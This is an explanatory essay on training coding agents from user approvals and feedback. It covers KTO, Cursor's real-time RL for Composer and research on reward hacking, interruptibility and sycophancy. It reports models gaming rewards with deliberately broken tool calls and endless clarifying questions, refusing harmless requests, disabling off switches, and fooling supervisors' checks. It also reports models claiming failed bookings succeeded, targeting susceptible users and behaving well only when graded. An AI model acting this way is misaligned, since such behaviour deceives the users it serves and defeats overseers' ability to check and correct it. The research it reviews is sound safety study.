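|---|---|
| 0 (discarded) | 37.2% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 1 (same as other rounds) | 41.8% |

Discarding the negative rounds lowered the score by 4.6 points. A round that annoyed the user probably still contained many competent steps, such as finding the right file and running valid commands, and discarding the round removed those examples from training. Slightly reducing the weight of negative rounds worked best, but the scores don't rise smoothly with the weight, so some of the 2.6-point advantage may be chance.

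### Learning from single labels

Imitation can give a rejected action less weight, but it can't push the model away from that action. Direct Preference Optimization can push the model away, but it needs two answers to the same request, and an approval log usually has only one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, is named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains against losses.

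As before, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model before training. For an action *y* in situation *x*, let

*r* = log( π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*) ).

This is positive if training has made the action more probable and negative if it has made it less probable. KTO raises the average of

- λ_D × σ( β × (*r* − *z*) ) for approved actions,
- λ_U × σ( β × (*z* − *r*) ) for rejected actions.

The baseline *z* estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from π₀. If the model makes a whole class of outputs more probable, *z* rises along with *r* and the score doesn't improve. To improve the score, the model has to learn what distinguishes the approved actions.

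Suppose training halves the probability of a rejected `git push`, so that *r* is −0.69. With β at 0.5 and *z* at 0, σ rises from 0.50 to 0.59. Each further halving raises σ by less. When β × (*r* − *z*) reaches 5 or −5, σ is so flat that an example has less than 3% of its maximum influence on training.

That flattening gives some protection against mistaken labels. If the model gives an approved action an extremely low probability, the reviewer may have clicked the wrong button, and KTO barely learns from the approval. But Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that KTO may also ignore examples that are hard to learn and important. Nor does the flattening protect against common mistakes, such as most reviewers approving `npm run analyze` without looking at the script, because those approvals don't look unusual.

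The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for having many more labels of one kind. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that

(λ_D × number of approvals) / (λ_U × number of rejections)

is between 1 and 1.5. In a log with 970 approvals and 30 rejections, setting λ_D to 1 puts λ_U between about 22 and 32. Every rejection then counts as much as 22 to 32 approvals, including the ones where the user had simply changed their mind. A developer should therefore remove those before training. Where preventing harm matters more than completing tasks, the recommendation allows an even higher weight on rejections.

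KTO matched or beat Direct Preference Optimization on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one test, it still did better with only 10% of the good examples, which left ten bad examples for each good one. An approval log consists mostly of good examples, so this test is only indirect evidence that KTO can work on a log with 97% approvals.

The Qwen Team's results are closer to the problem at hand. The team applied a version of KTO to whole rounds, pushing the model towards the positive ones and away from the negative ones, and kept plain imitation for the neutral ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, the model solved 59.8% of tasks, compared with 54.2% after plain imitation. On an internal benchmark, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. Changing the weights alone had added only one point on SWE-bench Verified. Negative reactions were evidently useful once the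 method could train the model to avoid the rounds that drew them.

### Reinforcement learning from a reward

These experiments used a fixed log, so the training data didn't include users' reactions to the agent's new behaviour. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model acts, a user reacts, the software converts the reaction into a reward, and training changes the model's probabilities before it acts again.

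The simplest published example is Cursor's Tab model, which suggests code as the user types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75 × *p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion below that. Copilot used a separate filter to hide weak suggestions, whereas Tab learns not to make them. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

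The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, and the suggestions the model stopped making were mostly ones they would have rejected. Withholding a suggestion was the right way to avoid a penalty here, because the user just keeps typing.

Cursor updates the model with a policy gradient. For each action *a* that the model took in situation *s*, training moves the model's numbers in the direction of

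reward × gradient of log π(*a* | *s*).

The gradient is the direction that makes the action more probable, so a positive reward makes the model more likely to repeat the action and a negative reward makes it less likely. Averaged over many actions, the reward-weighted gradient is the direction that raises the expected reward fastest, provided that the current model chose the actions.

Old data break that condition. Suppose an earlier version of an agent asked the user a question in 1% of cases and the current version asks in 50%. The old log contains few questions, so training would have to count each one 50 times, and a handful of odd reactions could dominate the update. Old data can also push a change too far. If users complained that the earlier version asked too little, training on those complaints again will make the agent ask even more, even if users think the current version already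 asks enough.

### Composer's five-hour loop

Cursor applied the same idea to Composer, its coding agent, in 2026. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes five steps in each cycle.

1. Users work with the current version of the model, and Cursor's software records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
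3. Training adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. The new version runs through a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark of coding tasks, to catch serious regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes to users and the cycle starts again.

A cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the model being trained. The rewards are still noisy, and the method needs large batches to make progress.

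Training on real users is appealing because they are hard to simulate. Cursor can reproduce a computer well enough for training, but a simulated user introduces errors of its own. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says that the model being trained can also sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and then tries tricks to get a better reward.

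Real users, however, don't clearly approve or reject most of an agent's work. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a critic, a model that predicts success from 24 features of the agent's behaviour and any available feedback. On tasks where the choice among eight attempts could affect the result, choosing with the critic beat choosing at random by 15.9 points. The Qwen Team decided against a learned reward model, arguing that it is a fixed approximation of what users want and that a stronger agent will find where it is wrong. Using the critic to choose among finished attempts exploits such errors much less than training the agent to maximise the critic's score would.

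Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions on live users. Edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Cursor doesn't give the number of users, the starting levels or the margins of error. Because Cursor can ship several versions a day, small gains could add up, but only if the measures still reflect what users want.

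### The broken tool calls

Some of Composer's tool calls are invalid, for example because an argument is missing. Cursor at first discarded these cases from the training data. Composer then learned to emit a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because discarded cases never received a negative reward.

In a hypothetical example, a success earns +1 and a failure earns −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so training makes real attempts less probable. A broken call produces no update, but it becomes more probable as a result. This happens on every task with less than a 50% chance of success.

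Jackson and colleagues don't say how they noticed the problem. The clearest sign would be broken calls becoming common on hard tasks while staying rare on easy ones. They fixed it by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. If a broken call also scores −1, the agent does better by making an attempt with an expected score of −0.6.

A developer cleaning a decision log can reasonably leave dismissed prompts out of an accuracy estimate, but leaving them out of training is riskier if the agent can influence which prompts users dismiss. An agent that writes long, confusing requests when it expects a rejection could turn some rejections into dismissals and avoid the penalty. Before excluding any kind of record, a developer should ask whether the agent could make that kind more common.

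### The clarifying questions

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. It couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became worse than editing. Without a change, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor saw the decline in its monitoring and adjusted the reward until the share stabilised. It hasn't published either version of the reward formula.

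A small model shows how free questions can always win. Suppose a good edit earns +1, a bad edit −1 and doing nothing 0. The agent may ask one question before it edits, and the answer halves its chance of failure. If the chance of success is *p*, attempting the edit straight away earns

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

After a question, the chance of failure is (1 − *p*)/2, so the expected reward is 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p*. This is higher than 2*p* − 1 for every *p* below 1.

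| Chance of success | Attempt now | Ask, no cost | Ask, cost 0.2 | Do nothing | Best choice with the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0 | Attempt |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | Attempt or ask |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | Ask |
| 30% | −0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | Ask |
| 10% | −0.80 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | Do nothing |

Without a penalty for asking, the agent asks even when it is 95% sure. If it can ask without limit and every answer helps a little, it never has a reason to start editing. Asking gains 1 − *p* over an immediate attempt, where *p* is the probability that the attempt succeeds. With a penalty of 0.2 per question to account for the user's time, asking is worthwhile only when *p* is below 80%.

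If the penalty for asking is 0.6, asking is never the best choice. The agent would attempt any edit that is even slightly more likely to succeed than fail, and do nothing about the rest. Setting the reward for doing nothing to zero lets the agent give up on a task with a 10% chance of success, which is sensible if it tells the user so. But if the penalty for a bad edit rises from 1 to 9, attempting an edit without asking is worth less than doing nothing whenever the chance of success is below 90%. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that exploit a lopsided reward in this way by refusing harmless or ambiguous requests.

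Rewarding the agent for asking questions can also cause problems. *InfoPO* (2026) describes a method that rewards questions for the information they bring in. The paper also checks whether the agent exploits this reward by asking broad questions, such as "Could you tell me more?", because a long reply greatly changes its next step. A useful question asks for a particular missing fact, such as an order number.

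The question hack could even have improved one of Cursor's published measures, the rate at which edits persist. Suppose users make 100 requests, of which 80 need an easy edit that persists 90% of the time and 20 need a risky edit that persists 40% of the time. An agent that always edits makes 72 + 8 = 80 lasting edits out of 100. An agent that asks questions instead of making the risky edits makes 72 lasting edits out of 80. The rate rises from 80% to 90%, but users get eight fewer lasting edits.

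If a measure counts only the cases where the agent acted, the agent can score well by acting only in easy cases. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source loop for code suggestions that trains a model on acceptance and releases the new version if its acceptance rate is higher. A model that suggested only closing brackets might meet that condition. Developers should also count how often the agent acts and how many requests it completes.

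### What theory says about interventions

Researchers studied how agents learn to avoid human intervention long before coding agents existed. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it receives nothing. Ignoring walking time, outdoor work has an average reward of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is less than the reward for sorting. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather have it outside.

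Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again, even if it has been interrupted before. Whether an agent learns this depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Two classic methods use the following estimates, where γ discounts later rewards.

- Q-learning: reward now + γ × value of the best next action
- Sarsa: reward now + γ × value of the next action actually taken

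Once the robot is outside, its best next action is to carry a box, which is worth 1. With γ close to 1, Q-learning estimates the value of going outside at about 1, whether or not it rains. Sarsa's estimate is about 0.5 because it includes the forced shutdowns. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't, but that Sarsa can be made safely interruptible if its updates use the action it would have chosen itself. The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, so interruptions can't be frequent enough to prevent this.

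They also warn in a footnote that deleting interrupted episodes from the data is likely to introduce its own bias, as happened when Cursor discarded some tool calls from its data.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the theory to any case in which the action carried out differs from the one the agent chose. In one experiment, an agent can work on a simulated task or a real one, and both have a flaw that lets it cheat for extra reward. Finishing the real task honestly earns a reward of 2, and cheating earns 3. In the simulation, honest work earns 0 and cheating earns 1. If the agent picks the real task, a supervisor first checks what it would do in the simulation. If it would cheat there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

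| Training method | Response to the supervisor | Learned behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, modified Sarsa | Ignores the intervention | Picks the real task, tries to cheat and is stopped | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Avoids the intervention | Picks the simulation and cheats there | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Exploits the check | Behaves well in the simulation and cheats on the real task | 3 |

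All 100 training runs of each method ended this way. Evolution strategies try variations of the whole agent and keep whichever get more reward, so they found the one behaviour that fooled the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the agents with the lowest reward may be the best ones here, because their attempts to cheat are easy to see.

An agent that ignores interventions can also ignore damage to its own actions. In another test, an agent could disable its own off switch. Agents trained with ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to do so, and those trained with the other two methods didn't. But when there was a bottle of whisky on the agent's path, the methods that had left the off switch alone led the agent to drink it, even though this made its later moves random.

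Neither paper settles this question for language models. Developers usually train these models with policy gradients, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safe. A policy gradient that uses the reward for a whole session increases the reward the agent actually receives, including the effects of interventions, so it probably behaves more like evolution strategies than Q-learning.

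Approval gates add a complication that neither paper covers. When the warehouse robot was shut down, it lost only the reward it would have earned. If a developer scores each rejection as −1, the intervention becomes a penalty, and even an agent trained with Q-learning will learn to avoid it. Some of this avoidance is intended, since the agent should stop proposing actions that users reject. But the agent gets the same reward whether it stops uploading passwords or finds an upload route that never triggers an approval request. To distinguish these outcomes, the developer has to penalise the unacceptable action wherever it happens, including in audited cases where nobody was asked for approval.

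When a reviewer edits a command before it runs, the reward should go to the edited command, and the original proposal should count as rejected. Suppose an agent proposes `rm -rf data/`, the reviewer changes it to `rm -rf dist/`, and the task succeeds. If the log records an approval and the session earns a reward, training can reinforce the original command, which would have deleted `data/`.

### Do real users catch the hacks?

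Jackson and colleagues concede that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because the agent can exploit any fault in how Cursor collects data and computes rewards. But they argue that hacks are also more likely to be noticed. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and will object. Their objections help reveal the fault that the agent exploited.

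This argument has some merit, since an agent that answers every request with another question will soon annoy real people, whereas a simulated user might keep answering forever. But by Cursor's own account, it caught the question hack by monitoring the share of responses with edits, and simulated training can be monitored too. In the Qwen Team's experiments, checking task quality and watching for forbidden shortcuts, such as looking up the published solution, cut the rate of tasks solved by cheating from 28.57% to 0.56%. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar monitoring in simulated training, where the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and at one point used only the terminal.

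Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, then raising it by definition gives a better model. That is true, but a reward built from users' reactions can only capture what users notice. Suppose a shortcut raises an agent's visible success rate from 80% to 85% and adds a security flaw to 2% of its work. A success earns +1, a failure −1, and a flaw that the user reports costs a further 10. If users notice one flaw in ten before Cursor computes the reward, the shortcut changes the average reward by

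0.10 − 0.002 × 10 = +0.08.

If users noticed every flaw, the change would be 0.10 − 0.02 × 10 = −0.10. Because they don't, training would spread the shortcut without any user having filed the bug report.

Rapid updates make it harder to learn from flaws that are discovered late. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. With a new version every five hours, up to 144 may have followed by the time a flaw surfaces after 30 days, and the record then describes a model that nobody uses any more. Some of the people harmed, such as customers whose data leak, may not be users. Others may stop using the product without complaint and provide no further data. Users' approvals are also unreliable evidence when the agent has persuaded or flattered them into approving its work.

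The tests before each release cover some of this, but if a model can distinguish a simulated environment from a real one, good behaviour in the tests is weaker evidence of how it behaves with users.

Cursor expects feedback to become rarer and clearer as agents work alone for hours and users judge the finished result. That should make it harder for an agent to earn reward by putting off the work. Users will also know less about how the agent produced the result. Someone who returns to a working feature after three hours has little reason to check whether the agent opened a password file.

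## How an agent learns to please reviewers instead of serving them

An agent trained on approvals loses no reward for flaws that reviewers miss. Training also reinforces the way the agent presents its work. Suppose reviewers approve a database change 70% of the time when the agent says it hasn't tested the change, and 85% of the time when it doesn't mention this. Training will teach the agent to omit the disclosure, although the change is just as risky. The agent can thus raise its approval rate by doing better work or by making bad work look better, and the log records only an approval in both cases.

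### Splitting the approval rate

A developer who knew the true quality of every action could split the approval rate into approvals of good work and mistaken approvals. The table shows this split for an invented agent before and after training.

| Share of all cases | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good work, approved | 60% | 58% |
| Bad work, wrongly approved | 5% | 24% |
| Rejected | 35% | 18% |
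| Approval rate | 65% | 82% |

Training has raised the approval rate by 17 points, but the amount of good work users get has fallen slightly and the amount of bad work has grown almost fivefold. The share of approvals that are mistakes has risen from one in 13 to more than one in four.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens. They study automatic verifiers, programs that check a model's answer against a known solution or a set of tests, rather than human reviewers. Let *p* be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of answers that are both accepted and correct is *p* × (1 − *q*), which changes at the rate

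(1 − *q*) × growth of *p* − *p* × growth of *q*.

The first term is the correct work gained because the verifier accepts more, and the second is the correct work lost because more of what it accepts is wrong. When the loss exceeds the gain, the reward rises while correctness falls. In the table, *q* rises from 7.7% to 29.3%. The extra approvals would have added 15.7 points of correct work if *q* had stayed at 7.7%, but the rise in *q* removes 17.7 points, so correctness falls by 2 points.

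Two effects can make *q* grow. First, accepted errors contribute to each training update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common. Second, learning from good work can also make these errors more likely. Suppose confident summaries are more common in good work than in rejected work, and most common in bad work that fools the reviewer. An agent that learns to write confident summaries will then produce more of the bad work that fools reviewers. In other cases, learning from good work can make these errors less likely.

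The effect of training on correctness can depend on how many accepted answers are wrong at the start. Moya and colleagues varied this share in a simplified simulation. The reward rose in all three cases they tested, but correctness improved with 10% wrong, improved and then declined with 30%, and declined from the start with 50%.

They also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers deliberately made cheating easy, so the result doesn't predict how often real products will be correct, but it shows how large the gap can be between a reward and the quality it is meant to measure.

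The training record alone can't show whether the verifier has accepted wrong answers. The verifier's verdict is the record's only information about correctness, so every prompt, answer, reward and update would look the same if all the accepted answers were correct. Moya and colleagues prove that any alarm based on this record would go off just as often when nothing was wrong. Similarly, a developer who has only approvals can't tell from them whether the approved work was correct.

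Unlike these verifiers, human reviewers complain, revert changes and write comments, all of which can provide evidence beyond the approval itself. But they also reject acceptable actions and may become less careful over time, whereas the analysis assumes a verifier that never changes and never rejects correct work. If reviewers relax because an agent's work usually looks fine, wrong approvals can increase even if the agent gets no further training.

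### Training that made errors more convincing

The clearest test with real people comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), who studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In this method, people judge a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and training then raises the predicted score.

In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote Python programs to solve difficult problems. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The evaluation used 250 questions per task. Evaluators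 judged work from before and after training without knowing which version of the model had produced it, and they earned more for correct judgments.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on careful judgments of similar answers and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

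| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong work approved, before | Wrong work approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. The evaluators put at least as much effort into programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

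Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing. Its programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which faulty programs could often pass. In one example, a faulty program from the trained model passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easy to find.

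When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model got better at the tasks and misled people far less often. This suggests that flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the model to mislead people.

The models were small and are now old, and the time limits were tight. Few people can read 5,000 tokens closely in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. But reviewers at an approval gate often have even less time and may see only the agent's own description. The programming reward was artificial, but it matched people's judgments almost as well as those judgments matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

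### Finding the users who can be fooled

The evaluators in that experiment were strangers to the model. An agent that works with the same person for an hour can learn what that person tends to approve and whether they check its work.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model is trained on feedback from its users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. A simulated user talked to the model and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these labels with KTO, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

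One of their four settings closely resembles an agent's work. A user asks the model to book a trip, the booking tool returns an error, and the user can't see the tool's output. Users tended to give negative feedback when the model mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book. When the researchers filtered out training conversations that another model judged harmful, the lies stopped, but the model learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect.

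In another setting, users discussed problems such as drug use with a chatbot that acted as a therapist. Only 2% of them gave positive feedback when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A simple calculation shows why an agent learns to single out such a small group during training. Suppose the susceptible 2% score encouragement as +1 and honest advice as −1, and everyone else does the reverse.

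| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 |
| Encouragement for the susceptible 2% only | 0.02 + 0.98 = 1.00 |

Targeting gets the most positive feedback, but it raises the share only from 98% to 100%, so a developer who looks at averages would see a slight improvement. Standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling or showing people what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests) didn't reveal the problem either. In the 2% case, the model's scores on them were the same as before training. Those benchmarks didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

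The model's written reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so it was not a reliable warning sign. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, but caution that such text may not reflect how the model reaches its answer.

The study involved no real users. In the main version, the susceptible users' profiles included a hint that they were gullible, which made them easier to identify, but the result also held without that hint. The study therefore shows that an agent can learn in training to identify and exploit a small group of users, but not how large such a group is in practice.

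At an approval gate, an agent might learn to target susceptible moments rather than susceptible people. Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session. An agent that can see how many requests the user has already approved could learn to save doubtful actions for later. This extrapolates from the simulated results, but the agent would need only its conversation history to do it.

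### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, a milder form of the problem appeared in a widely used product. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI initially judged that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, but it doesn't say how much of the shift came from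 the ratings.

A hypothetical example shows how a modest change in weighting can tip the balance. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest answer wins:

- Honest: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71
- Flattering: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69

At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though the main reward is still higher for the honest answer.

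OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user test was unlikely to catch the fault because it relied on measures such as thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, and the update had trained the model on thumbs ratings. A model that had learned to win a thumbs-up with flattery would do well on both measures. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

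This case partly supports Cursor's argument that real users expose reward hacking. Within two days of the full release, user feedback and other signals made the problem clear. But real users also took part in the earlier test, and their approval helped get the update released.

### What Meta learned from users' reactions

Meta has published a more detailed account of why such reactions mislead. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in conversations on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta aimed to increase engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people used the product.

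The team trained models to predict whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, add a "love" emoji, give a thumbs-up, give a thumbs-down or write feedback. It found several biases in these models.

- Users often skipped the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. Composer's reward had the opposite fault.
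- Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. The predictor learned to favour flattery.
- The share of positive reactions varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. The predictor could do well by recognising the use instead of judging the reply.
- The predictor gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest reply.

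Approval logs probably have similar biases. If users reject deletions far more often than test runs, a predictor can score well by recognising deletions without learning which ones are safe. If users approve a request because the previous five went well, the predictor may treat that approval as evidence that the sixth request was good too.

V12, one version of Meta's model, failed after training pushed a learned reward too far. To compare versions, the team measured how often a reward model preferred the new version's replies to the old one's. Successful versions usually won between 50% and 65% of these comparisons. V12 won 70.7% according to a reward model trained on user traffic, but only 43.7% according to one trained on internal traffic. In a live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%, and how regularly people used the model hardly changed. V12 also used far more emojis. Nie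 and colleagues concluded that training had moved V12 towards replies that the reward model couldn't judge reliably.

After this failure, and because of the biases, the team used the reaction predictors only to help rank candidate replies, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the software generated several replies, scored them and kept the best one as a training example if its score was high enough. Only the predictors for continuing and for a thumbs-up were consistent enough for this. The team left out the predictor for a "love" reaction, although it had regarded that reaction as strong evidence of a good reply.

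Ranking is safer than reinforcement learning because it can only choose among replies the model already writes. If one reply in 1,000 is pure flattery, choosing the best of eight can raise that share to at most eight in 1,000 in one round, even if the predictor always scores flattery highest. Reinforcement learning with the same predictor would keep increasing the share. Ranking doesn't remove the bias, though, because the chosen replies become training data, and the share can grow again in the next round.

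Bad habits can also come from the training prompts. In one experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model, so emojis couldn't raise a reply's score. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model being trained imitated the emojis in earlier messages. A developer who notices an unwanted habit in an agent should check the training prompts as well as reviewers' decisions.

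The Meta results also can't show whether users were better off. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch raised engagement, and one of them increased how much active users engaged by 19.4%. People may chat longer because they enjoy the conversation or because the model has learned to keep them there, and engagement rises in both cases.

### When the model reasons about its grader

A model can learn any of these habits without having a concept of a reviewer. A more capable model may also work out what its grader (whatever scores its output) rewards. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking. A game-playing agent that steers a boat in circles to collect points is hacking its reward, but it has no concept of reward. A model that avoids cheating on tests only because it expects a grader to notice is seeking reward,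 even though its behaviour is fine.

A reward-seeking agent may behave well only where it expects someone to check. Reviewers could then infer little from its approval record about what it does elsewhere.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a way to measure it.

1. Make two copies of the same model.
2. Train one copy on invented documents that describe a grader who rewards finishing the task and company leaders who value honesty. Train the other on documents with these preferences reversed.
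3. Give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

Any difference in how the two copies behave shows how strongly the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. The researchers didn't just state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise the test and give the answer it thought the evaluators wanted.

They applied the method to versions saved during a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish its work only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

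| Stage of training | Promise broken if the grader rewards completion | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded. The researchers found a similar trend in 14 coding tests with harmless preferences, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Over the training run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers, while its choices between other authorities changed little. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others. In a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that had been trained to cheat on tests, the average shift towards the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original gpt-oss-120b.

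These results show that a model can behave honestly because it believes honesty earns reward, and that it may stop when that belief changes. The graders were automatic, so the results don't show that training on human approvals has the same effect. The versions of o3 were also not the one OpenAI released.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it isn't strong evidence against the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking. The amount and variety of training may make the difference.

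Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, suggests why variety could matter. It sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

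Training on more kinds of task gives narrow tricks fewer chances to earn reward, but it doesn't reduce the chances for a general strategy such as working out what the grader wants. If 10,000 training attempts are split evenly among 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind has 1,000 chances to earn reward. If they are split among 1,000 kinds, it has 10. The general strategy has 10,000 chances in both cases. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough.

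Developers who train on approvals could combine logs from coding, email and travel booking, which should make it harder for an agent to exploit a quirk of one product. But a person decides in all of these logs, so combining them might also teach the agent to predict what the reviewer will approve, since that would be rewarded in every product. None of these studies tested this with approval logs, and the failed replication is a reason not to assume it.

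### Isn't approval what users want?

An agent that learns what its users approve may be doing its job. If a user shortens every email the agent drafts, learning to write short ones will win it more approvals and serve the user better. A developer who distrusts this improvement may be putting their own taste ahead of the user's.

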